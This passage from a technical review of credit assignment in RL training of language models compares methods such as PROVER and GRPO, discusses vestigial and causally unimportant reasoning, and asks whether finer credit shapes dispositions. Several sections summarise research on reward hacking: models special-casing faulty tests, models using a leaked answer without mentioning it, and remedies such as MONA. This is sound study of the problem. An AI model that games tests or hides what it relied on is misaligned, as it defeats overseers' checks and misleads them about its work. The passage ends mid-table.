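| Budget-matched GRPO | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| GiGPO | 85.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| SPO-tree | 57.0 | 38.5 | 31.7 | 42.4 |
| SPO-chain | 75.9 | 47.8 | 27.7 | 50.5 |
| CriticSearch | 85.1 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 54.3 |
| PROVER | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
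| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | | |
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| Budget-matched GRPO | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 59.9 |
| SPO-tree | 92.3 | 46.0 | 42.9 | 60.4 |
| SPO-chain | 94.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

The paper's headline gains for PROVER over GRPO, 9.91% and 7.12%, are relative and equal 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points. Against budget-matched GRPO, PROVER gains 5.8 and 4.6 points on average and leads in all six settings.

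The budget match favors GRPO in the amount of text generated, but not in running time. Continuations are shorter than complete attempts, so with the larger model PROVER generated only 2–17% more text than plain GRPO, while budget-matched GRPO made 9–33% more attempts. On SearchQA, however, a training step took 62% longer with PROVER than with plain GRPO (2.25 minutes against 1.39), while budget-matched GRPO made only about 21% more attempts. The judge also cost 4 to 11 cents per step.

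This is a weak test of larger groups because the average group grew only from 8 attempts to between 9 and 11, which should reduce noise only slightly. Budget-matched GRPO did a little worse on average than plain GRPO, and 3.5 points worse on WebShop with the smaller model. Extra attempts have no obvious reason to hurt performance, so differences of a few points may come from chance in training, which the paper's error bars don't measure because they cover only repeated evaluations. A lead in all six settings is harder to attribute to chance.

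The SPO results are weaker evidence about that method, because Jung and colleagues found that the original needed too much computation for long tasks and ran reduced versions instead. Their version of SPO-chain, for instance, divided only some of the successful attempts, each into thirds.

In another control, the researchers replaced PROVER's judge with a random choice of segment, and the larger model averaged 59.7%, about the same as GRPO. On SearchQA, 19.5% of random segments showed a positive gain, compared with 62.5% of those the judge chose. Most of PROVER's benefit therefore depended on choosing where to sample continuations, and GRPO lacks that guidance even with an equal sampling budget. PROVER also beat CriticSearch, which has such guidance, by 5.1 and 2.1 points, which suggests that testing the judge's choice is better than relying on it untested. With the stronger GPT-5.4 as judge,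 the average was 62.4%, lower than with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

PROVER's credit is biased, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, because it keeps positive estimates and discards negative ones. If the chance of success is 50% both before and after a useless segment, the segment still earns about +0.10 on average. Some of the judge's preferences can therefore influence training even though they didn't help. PROVER also never lowers credit, so it reinforces a mistake in a successful attempt as much as uniform credit does.

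### How often studies match budgets

Zhang checked how 42 credit-assignment papers reported their experiments. Forty compared their method with one that credits the whole response or attempt, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Twenty-one matched them partly, and matching did not apply to the other two. Twenty-one papers quantified the overhead of their method.

The papers give less evidence on whether their gains could be due to chance. Ten repeated the training, seven repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no uncertainty. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning within a single response repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. The sample is not random, but the audit is still a good reason to discount gains of one or two points.

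According to Zhang, no paper systematically answers whether a fixed budget is better spent on more responses or on finer credit. Zhang conjectures that more responses are better for short reasoning and finer credit is better for long tasks with tools.

### Which to choose in each setting

Most steps in VinePPO's mathematics solutions changed nothing, which resembles the favourable case in the calculation above. VinePPO also needed less wall-clock time than PPO. On short reasoning, it may therefore beat a larger group with the same compute, contrary to Zhang's conjecture, but its experiments did not give GRPO the extra samples. Larger groups are the safer choice because they are simpler and their benefit is better established.

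Extra sampling to estimate step values is hardest to justify for long reasoning. Sampling at every step takes too much compute, and TreeRL's advantage disappeared when it trained on as many responses as the baseline. Larger batches and better clipping are more sensible to try first. Finer credit methods that need no extra generation, such as selecting tokens or using a small critic, can be added afterwards.

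The best budget-matched evidence for finer credit comes from agents with many turns. Besides PROVER's results, Tree-GRPO with a budget of four attempts beat GRPO with 16. However, the largest gains come from models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and Tree-GRPO's lead was smaller on larger models. Both methods also need to return to an earlier state. Zhang notes that resetting a software container or browser session can take seconds to minutes, and that some actions, such as posting to a website, have effects outside the training environment. When resets are slow or impossible, it is more practical to compare steps across complete attempts, as GiGPO does. In the PROVER study, though, GiGPO's average was slightly below GRPO's on the larger model.

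## Habits that trained models picked up without needing them

Most comparisons of credit methods measure accuracy, but training can also change how a model writes without affecting its accuracy. An *incidental behaviour* is a habit that appeared in rewarded responses but did not help earn the reward. Researchers have found many habits in trained models that look useless, but their presence does not show how they arose.

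### Three ways a habit can spread

A habit may spread because the reward favoured it, because it happened to accompany success, or because it helped early in training and later became useless. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The reward favoured the habit | Adding the habit to an otherwise identical response raises its score |
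| It accompanied success by chance | Repeated runs from the same starting model develop different habits, and larger groups weaken the effect |
| It helped early and later became useless | Removing it lowers accuracy at an early stage of training but not at a late one |

Any such test should first check whether the model already had the habit before training. A habit can also become more common in every training run without ever helping, because it shares weights with a useful behavior.

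To see how a habit can outlive its use, suppose a model sometimes states a relevant fact before it answers. It does so with probability $q$, and its chance of success is $a$ if it states the fact and $b$ if it does not. The expected update to the logit behind this choice is

$$q(1-q)(a-b).$$

With $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, the update is +0.075, so the model states the fact more and more often. It also learns to answer correctly without stating the fact. Once $b$ reaches 0.9, the update is zero, and the model goes on stating the fact as often as before. The exact advantage is then zero too, so finer credit would not remove the habit. A small penalty would remove it. If stating the fact lowered the reward by 0.01, the update at $q = 0.5$ would be −0.0025, which is slight but always in the same direction.

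### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) argues that much of the reasoning trained models write is left over in this way, like an organ that has lost its function. The main example comes from Andy Arditi and colleagues, who trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule, but its written reasoning was irrelevant and did not mention the rule.

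Biddulph predicted that this model would give much the same answers without its reasoning. Arditi tested the prediction by making the model start its response with the recommendation.

| How the trained model answered | Answers that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| After writing its reasoning | 99.5% |
| Immediately, with the original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediately, with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

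The model therefore mostly gave the same answers, but its error rate rose from 0.5% to between 19% and 26%. Biddulph attributes the errors to the unfamiliar format, though the reasoning may also have helped on some applications. Giving the model the reasoning from a different application would keep the format familiar, which would help separate the two explanations. The test also covers only the end of training and does not show that the reasoning was ever useful. Biddulph notes that the task is simple enough to do without reasoning.

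Arditi and colleagues also varied the hidden rule and measured how often the model mentioned the attribute the rule depended on. A model that mentioned income usually went on to decide correctly when the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, but incorrectly when the rule was to approve only those with a negative net income. Training tended to increase mentions of an attribute if using it early in training had been associated with correct answers, and to suppress them if it had been associated with wrong ones.

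Biddulph describes this as reinforcement of text that correlates with reward without causing it. For plain text, correlating with reward and causing it are mostly the same, because sampling works much like a randomised experiment. Under the reversed rule, mentioning income did make a wrong decision more likely. Exact advantages would also have discouraged mentioning income, so the effect is not due to uniform credit.

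Biddulph uses the same account to explain a finding by Anthropic. Outcome rewards made a model slightly more likely to mention that it had used an answer leaked in its prompt, but this improvement soon levelled off. Once the model can use the leaked answer without mentioning it, mentioning it no longer brings extra reward.

A commenter replied that such text would mostly disappear if developers also penalised length. Biddulph agreed that this would probably work, but advised against it because the model might learn to hide its reasoning in fewer words. On the loan task, the model would probably learn to write no reasoning. Neither of them tested this, but the formula above supports the reply, since even a small penalty decides a choice that otherwise doesn't affect the reward. A length penalty lowers the score of the whole response, so it can be used with uniform credit.

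A chess experiment gives some evidence that text a model writes can be useful only early in training. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose moves under different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it settled on responses of about 200 tokens. With a limit of 512, training did not converge, although 200-token responses would have fit. The model may have needed the extra length only while it was learning. But the shorter limit may also have cut off too many early responses before they reached an answer.

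### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined many more tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They measured whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning and whether a reader could get the answer from that reasoning.

To compute the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), they cut the reasoning off after each token $k$ and measure $p_k$, the probability that the model would now give its original answer. With all $T$ tokens of reasoning, this probability is $p_T$. Then

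$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, here applied to the chances of giving or not giving that answer. If the answer is equally likely throughout, CIR is 0. With logarithms to base 2, an answer that jumps from impossible to certain halfway through gives a CIR of 0.5, and one that does so a tenth of the way through gives 0.1. A low value can therefore also mean that the model settled the answer early and spent the rest of its reasoning checking it.

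The *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) is measured by deleting the answer from the reasoning and asking another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of responses for which the two attempts agree. The test is lenient because the attempts can agree even if the reasoning skips steps, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

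Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded problems. Accuracy generally rose, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a matrix transformation task, for example, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never computed the intermediate matrices.

The researchers then trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ones that reasoned. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the loan test, because the models that answered directly had been trained to do so.

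Tasks that ended with low scores tended to have started with them. The correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This suggests that much of this reasoning was never useful, rather than that it became useless during training. The idea that the reasoning is left over from when it was useful is plausible only for tasks where CIR started high and then fell, and confirming it would take measurements during training.

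However, both measures reliably increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, probably because the model could not have improved so much on them without working through the steps in writing.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, even a few explanations helped:

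| Number of explanations | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the model had not learned to do it usefully from outcome rewards alone.

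The other remedy was to add a response's CIR or SR to its outcome reward. Adding either one generally improved both, without lowering accuracy. Every token in a response still received the same credit, so the model could learn to reason in a way that mattered even with uniform credit.

### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Reasoning can also influence the answer and still be wrong. Estimates of how often flawed reasoning leads to correct answers differ widely. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had Qwen3-32B judge correct responses from three models and found flaws in 20–40% of them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the flawed share of correct responses stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few such cases on MATH500, where a wrong argument is unlikely to reach the right answer by luck. Such cases were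 frequent when models had to pick the better of two responses, since a guess is right half the time.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a flaw. Ding and colleagues count any response with an invalid step as flawed, which includes the earlier response about odd numbers, even though the model corrected its miscount.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified by hand 131 flaws in responses that reached the right answer, taken from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outcomes. In 34 cases, the most common kind, the model applied an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the model jumps to the correct result after a confused or invalid derivation. On problems with miracle steps, the correct answer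 was among the model's 64 most likely direct guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers before reinforcement learning. If so, writing down a remembered answer raises the chance of success, and exact advantages would reinforce the jump more precisely than uniform credit does.

#### Why outcome rewards can still favour sound reasoning

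Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning because it succeeds more often. Let $p_s$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ their success rate and $\beta$ the success rate of the others. In large groups, the average credits before scaling are

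$$(1-p_s)(\alpha-\beta) \text{ for sound reasoning,} \qquad -p_s(\alpha-\beta) \text{ for flawed reasoning.}$$

If 40% of responses are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are flawed and succeed 30% of the time, the average credit is +0.36 for sound responses and −0.24 for flawed ones. A third of the correct responses are flawed, and each of them receives +0.46, but flawed responses fail more often than they succeed, and each failure receives −0.54. The high shares of flawed responses that Ding and colleagues report are therefore compatible with training that discourages flawed reasoning on average.

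Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after outcome-reward training. With enough attempts per problem, the original model found correct answers to as many problems as the trained one. When they also required sound reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23. In their own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily, but it stayed constant in the study by Ding and colleagues, which used a smaller model and a different judge.

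The argument fails if flawed reasoning succeeds as often as sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's initial training may leave it with biases that happen to produce the right answer, which outcome rewards would then reinforce. Even when sound reasoning succeeds more often, the pressure towards it can be very weak. Suppose that 70% of responses to an easy question use sound reasoning and always succeed, while the rest use flawed reasoning and succeed 95% of the time. The average credit for flawed reasoning is then only −0.035 before scaling, and about 78% of groups of 16 contain no failures and so produce no update. In the training run by Wen and colleagues, the model eventually answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Exact advantages would not help much, because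 a flaw that rarely changes the answer has an advantage close to zero.

Lucky guesses raise a similar concern. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took the first 90% of the reasoning from correct responses and had the model finish it again. Some of the new answers were wrong, and some continuations of failed responses were correct. The paper concludes that outcome rewards reinforce poor reasoning that got lucky and discourage good reasoning that did not. Uniform credit does cause this within a single update, but the effect averages out over many samples, as with the earlier miscount, so lucky guesses add noise without creating a lasting preference for poor reasoning.

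#### When the answer stops following from the reasoning

Kim and colleagues found a sharper decline in chess. They first taught two 8-billion-parameter models a fixed format of listing candidate moves, stating a win rate for each and then picking one. They then trained the models with GRPO, where the reward was another network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Accuracy rose from about 21% to 53–54%. But the share of positions in which the model picked the move it had rated highest fell from 96% to 72% for the Qwen model and from 98% to 31% for the Llama model.

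The paper reports a similar result on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 45% to 76%, while the share of final answers that matched the conclusion of the reasoning fell from 82% to 62%. The abstract says the arithmetic within the reasoning also got worse, but the paper's figures show a slight improvement, from 63.8% to 65.8% of calculations correct.

In chess, the stated win rates had evidently lost much of their influence on the chosen move. Once that happens, errors in them no longer lower the reward, and random drift can make them worse. Uniform credit may be partly responsible, because it keeps updating text that no longer affects the reward, while exact advantages would change that text only through shared weights. The decline in both models could still be due to chance, because they started close to perfect consistency and almost any change would have lowered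 it. A run with finer credit would test whether uniform credit contributed, but Kim and colleagues changed the reward instead.

#### Remedies that change the score

Three of these studies reduced the problem by changing how they scored responses:

| Study | Change to the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Correct responses with flawed reasoning score 0, sound ones 1 and wrong ones −1 | Fewer flawed responses and higher accuracy |
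| Mang and colleagues | A judge marks the whole solution against criteria written for that problem | 71% fewer miracle steps |
| Kim and colleagues | Extra reward for statements that a program can verify | In chess, 98–99% of moves matched the stated win rates, at about the same accuracy |

In all three, each response still gets a single number and every token receives the same credit. The original reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so dividing it more finely among tokens would not have added this information.

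Ding and colleagues' scoring also allows for flawed reasoning being useful early in training. A response that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning earns positive credit as long as wrong responses outnumber sound ones in its group, and negative credit once sound ones are in the majority. In a preliminary run, they scored flawed responses as failures from the start. Compared with ordinary outcome rewards, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. The slower start suggests that flawed solutions help a model that cannot yet produce sound ones.

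More detailed scores can create new habits. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model learned to leave out uncertain steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) got its highest share of logically valid reasoning, 60%, by weighting step rewards at 90% and the outcome reward at 10%. It measured this on only 45 questions, so small differences between its reward schemes mean little.

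### Redundant steps

Redundant steps can be correct and still contribute nothing to the answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* that uniform credit preserves such steps by reinforcing them along with the useful ones. Their method, RECAP, gives redundant steps less credit when a response succeeds.

In RECAP, a language model first marks which earlier steps each step relies on, and whether it needs them, uses them only as context or just restates them. The final answer starts with a *responsibility* of 1 and passes it back to the steps it relies on, which pass their shares back in the same way. Steps that the answer needs get more than steps that only provide context, and restated material gets nothing. RECAP then combines each step's responsibility with how much the step raises the log-probability of the correct answer, giving a weight $w$ that averages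 1 over the tokens of a response. In an experiment that tested each part of the method, each token received $0.7 + 0.3w$ times its usual credit.

To see what changed, Zhou and colleagues counted *dead ends*, meaning steps with no chain of dependencies leading to the final answer. The ranges cover three language models that labelled the same responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Version | Dead-end steps | Average number of steps |
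|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.7–29.1% | 12.7 |
| GRPO | 19.5–25.3% | 9.3 |
| GRPO with a simple length penalty | 9.6–13.6% | 7.5 |
| RECAP | 5.4–5.7% | 4.3 |

Dead ends were already common before training, and GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit, made them only slightly less common. Adding a length penalty while keeping credit uniform roughly halved the share of dead ends, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. RECAP reached 74.2%, with responses 18% shorter than GRPO's.

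Uneven credit shortened responses even when it went to the wrong steps, so better credit does not fully explain the reduction in length. When the researchers shuffled the responsibility scores among the steps of each response, the average length was 340 tokens, compared with 352 for RECAP. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%, so crediting the right steps did improve accuracy. The study's comparison of dead ends does not include the shuffled version. On a second model, which DeepSeek had trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, RECAP was more accurate than GRPO on all four benchmarks, but its responses were longer.

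A failed attempt may also have been a reasonable choice at the time, because a model that doesn't know which approach will work has to try some. Tracing dependencies back from the final answer cannot distinguish such an attempt from pointless repetition.

### Illegible text

A 2025 study by Jose, cited in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), found that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible and seemingly nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. The 2026 paper suggests that this habit arose when developers trained the models with outcome rewards on unfamiliar tasks. An outcome reward doesn't favor readable reasoning, so wording can drift where it doesn't affect the outcome.

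But illegible text may still be useful to a model. The same paper describes work in which models, given only a prompt, compressed text into a form that language models could read but people could not. One could test whether a model needs the illegible passages by deleting or rewording them and checking whether accuracy falls. If the model needs them, finer credit would preserve them. Otherwise, it could reduce the drift but would not bring back ordinary English. Methods such as TACO, which reduces the positive credit given to stray, improbable tokens, might discourage some of this text, but gains in accuracy don't show whether the reasoning has become easier to read.

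### The goblins

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors to a reward that favoured such metaphors. The habit grew starting with GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch in November 2025. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

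OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. To check whether that reward was responsible for the habit, OpenAI compared its scores for responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to score the responses with those words higher. This is good evidence that the reward favoured the habit, though responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Changing only the word and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

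The habit then spread to places where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also used its models' responses as examples for later fine-tuning, and many examples in GPT-5.5's data contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

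Uniform credit probably did little to start the goblin habit. If mentioning a goblin raised the score, the word had a positive advantage, and finer credit would have reinforced it more directly. Shared weights can explain why the habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, and they would have the same effect under finer credit. The reuse of responses in fine-tuning is closer to a uniform-credit problem, because standard fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate every token of an example. The model therefore learns the goblins along with whatever made the response worth keeping.

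## Whether finer credit changes which dispositions training instils

A *disposition* is a tendency that carries over to new situations, whereas some habits appear only in the kind of task that produced them. For example, a model that learns to exploit faulty tests in programming exercises has a disposition to exploit flawed checks if it also exploits other kinds that it never met in training. We cannot tell from training reward whether a model has such a disposition, because two models can earn the same reward and still behave differently elsewhere.

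There is almost no direct evidence on whether finer credit changes dispositions. A direct test would train several copies of a model with uniform credit and several with token-level credit until all earned the same reward, then compare their behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *Steering RL Training* describes a suitable setting, in which models train in an environment with a loophole and a baseline model trains without the loophole, but it compares interventions other than finer credit.

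The 2026 comparisons of credit methods measure task performance. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) compares GRPO with and without token rewards, keeping other settings identical, and finds the largest gains on competition-level problems. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) reports gains of 0.8–1.1 percentage points in mathematics. *AnchorCredit* (2026) tests a model that predicts product attributes, and varies which tokens get extra credit. The error in predicted weights was 30.9% with GRPO, 30.8% when only the output values got extra credit, and 25.3% when only the reasoning did. Where credit falls can therefore affect accuracy considerably, but none of these results concerns behaviour on unrelated tasks.

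### Reward as reinforcement of computations

The main argument that finer credit should matter starts from the claim that reward strengthens certain computations in a network. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is best understood this way, not as a goal that the trained system adopts. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. It doesn't automatically create a desire for reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That dispute is about what trained agents pursue, and the argument about credit needs only the claim that reward strengthens computations.

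If reward strengthens the computations that led to it, uniform credit seems to strengthen irrelevant ones too. A correct response may contain an idle thought about cheating, and its tokens receive the same positive credit as the solution's. Exact per-token advantages would give those tokens zero credit if the thought had no effect on the outcome.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Turner's essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but a correction in November 2022 says this "is not true in general". The gradient makes the sampled tokens more likely through whichever weight changes do so most readily, and these may not involve the computation that produced the tokens. Second, failed responses cancel the idle thought's credit on average if the thought makes no difference to success. Uniform credit therefore strengthens more computations than finer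 credit does in a single update, but not consistently over many updates.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes the related argument that a single score for the whole response increases the risk of reward hacking. When nearly all tokens receive credit of the same sign, a few patterns with a large influence on the score can dominate the update. The derivation assumes that the predicted value of most prefixes is small compared with the reward, so most tokens receive nearly the full reward. A group baseline weakens that assumption. More importantly, a pattern that strongly raises the score has a large advantage, so exact credit would concentrate on it even more.

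### What an equal expected gradient leaves open

The opposing argument is that, as proved earlier, an unbiased finer estimate has the same expected gradient as uniform credit, so only the noise and the path of learning differ.

This is correct, but it doesn't cover many of the finer methods in use. Methods that discard the signs of their estimates, keep only positive ones or skip low-entropy tokens change the expected gradient. Zhang adds that even estimates from sampled continuations are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them, and only if the samples are independent and the assumptions about the reward hold.

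An equal expected gradient also does not guarantee an equal expected step. Developers commonly use Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by its recent root-mean-square size. Noise increases the divisor and so shrinks the average step. Suppose a model makes a choice between two equally likely options, controlled by one logit, and the average reward is 0.5. The table gives the approximate average step as a share of the step Adam would take without noise, with one response per update:

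| Chance of success after each option | Uniform credit | Exact advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.02 | 1 |

With uniform credit, the model learns the decisive choice about 40 times as fast as the slight one, whereas with exact advantages it learns both at the same rate. Finer credit could therefore make a model learn sooner the choices that raise the reward only slightly, including undesirable ones. Averaging over 1,024 responses that all contain the slight choice raises its share under uniform credit from 0.02 to 0.54, so finer credit makes much less difference in large batches. Shared weights would also change these numbers.

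#### Equally rewarded solutions

Noise matters most when several solutions earn the same reward, because the reward then doesn't determine which one the model learns. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* shows how much can depend on which solution that is. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received an output and the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, and had to find two inputs that produce that output. After training, the model solved about 90% of such problems, including ones with functions it had not seen. In 85% of its responses, it worked backwards through the function instead of guessing whole strings.

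On three harder sets of problems, the model worked backwards less than half the time, and in most of its failures it guessed endlessly. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. A second model, trained on an equal mixture of these problems and ones with exactly one solution, was about as accurate on the familiar problems, but worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder ones and solved far more of them.

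The two models also seemed to choose their strategy differently. On the harder problems, a simple classifier could predict the first model's strategy from its internal state before the model had written any reasoning. For the second model, prediction became reliable only after the model had analysed the function.

Both models trained with uniform credit, so the difference in disposition came from the choice of training problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also finds that what carries over from training depends on the data. In one of its experiments, a small network trained with outcome rewards on problems of at most four steps also handled problems of up to eleven. Models trained with uniform credit can therefore generalise well or poorly.

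Finer credit could still affect which of several correct solutions the model learns. In the noise-free case described earlier, the correct solution that starts out most probable eventually takes all the probability. With noisy updates, another solution sometimes overtakes it by chance. Finer credit should reduce this noise, making repeated runs more alike and their results more dependent on the model's initial probabilities. That helps if the model already favours the strategy that generalises, but otherwise it makes the model more likely to learn a worse one.

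Uniform credit could also affect dispositions through shared weights, because noise in the updates for neutral tokens changes weights that the model uses elsewhere. If a change lowers reward on the training tasks, later updates correct it, but nothing corrects a change that shows up only on unfamiliar tasks. The noise could therefore affect dispositions more than it affects training accuracy. Because its direction is random, it should make dispositions vary widely between runs, and a study would need many runs to detect that finer credit had reduced this variation.

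Some evidence suggests that the path of learning affects which dispositions a model acquires. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean ones. When they restricted updates to directions from a clean run, models training on mathematics took longer to start exploiting shortcuts. But this restriction also changes the expected update, so the result does not show that reducing noise alone would have the same effect.

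### Correct outcomes with suspect reasoning

The experiment that best supports finer credit used supervised training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to make a model more inclined to exploit tests by training it only on responses that did not exploit them. Each problem required a short program and came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

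The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests even if this took special exceptions. It produced hacks 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones without hacks, and filtered the result again with a language model as judge. They also checked many of the responses by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 responses.
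3. They fine-tuned the model on these responses with the encouraging prompt removed.

The trained model produced significantly more hacks than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in place during training, the rate of hacks fell, although that training also used only responses without hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the responses. Half of the 146 responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test case as incorrect. In one response, the model considered working around the wrong expectations, then decided to implement the correct logic first. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate every token, so it learned this attention to tests along with the honest program.

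Hidden statistical traces of the encouraging prompt could also have contributed. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses, because such traces might not carry over to a different model. Hacks became more common in GPT-4o and less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. But in every model the rate was higher than after training with the prompt left in place, so hidden traces do not explain the whole effect.

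A more direct test would train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Several commenters suggested this, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable, but the post does not include it. One commenter also pointed out that the experiment is about the content of the written reasoning, whereas Turner's essay is about the internal computation that produces the text. The results cover only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

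#### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The proof that neutral tokens receive no average push requires that the responses come from the model and prompt being trained. Here they came from a different prompt. Suppose the model mentions tests in 20% of its responses to the plain prompt, an invented figure, compared with the 50% in the training data. For a logit that controls this choice, the average supervised update is the difference,

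$$0.5 - 0.2 = +0.3.$$

Sampling from the plain prompt would give a different result. If mentioning tests had no effect on honesty, 20% of the honest responses would mention them and the average update would be zero. If half of the responses that mention tests also exploited them and none of the others did, only 11% of the honest responses would mention tests. The average update would then be −0.09, so training on honest responses would discourage even mentioning tests.

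Ordinary reinforcement learning with a perfect grader should therefore not produce this effect in the same way, even though it gives every token the same credit. Azarbal and colleagues likewise say their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit tests. The experiment does show that correct final answers do not guarantee good dispositions when the responses come from elsewhere, such as another prompt or an earlier model.

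In that situation, token-level credit could make a real difference. Weighting each token by its advantage for an honest outcome would give little or negative credit to planning around the wrong test, and positive credit to the later decision to write the correct program. Training on the programs alone would be a crude version of this, because it would give no credit to any of the reasoning.

### Limiting how far back reward reaches

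A change to the credit rule has altered the strategy that models learn, but it also changed what they were trained to maximise. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide a task into steps, each ending when the model receives a reward or a response from the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step for all the reward that follows it, whereas myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) credits it only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

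In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first step earned a reward for valid, correct tests, regardless of how much they covered. The second earned a reward for passing them. Invented numbers show the incentive, assuming that the model is equally likely to write either kind of test:

| First step | Reward for the tests | Average reward for the program | Credit, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
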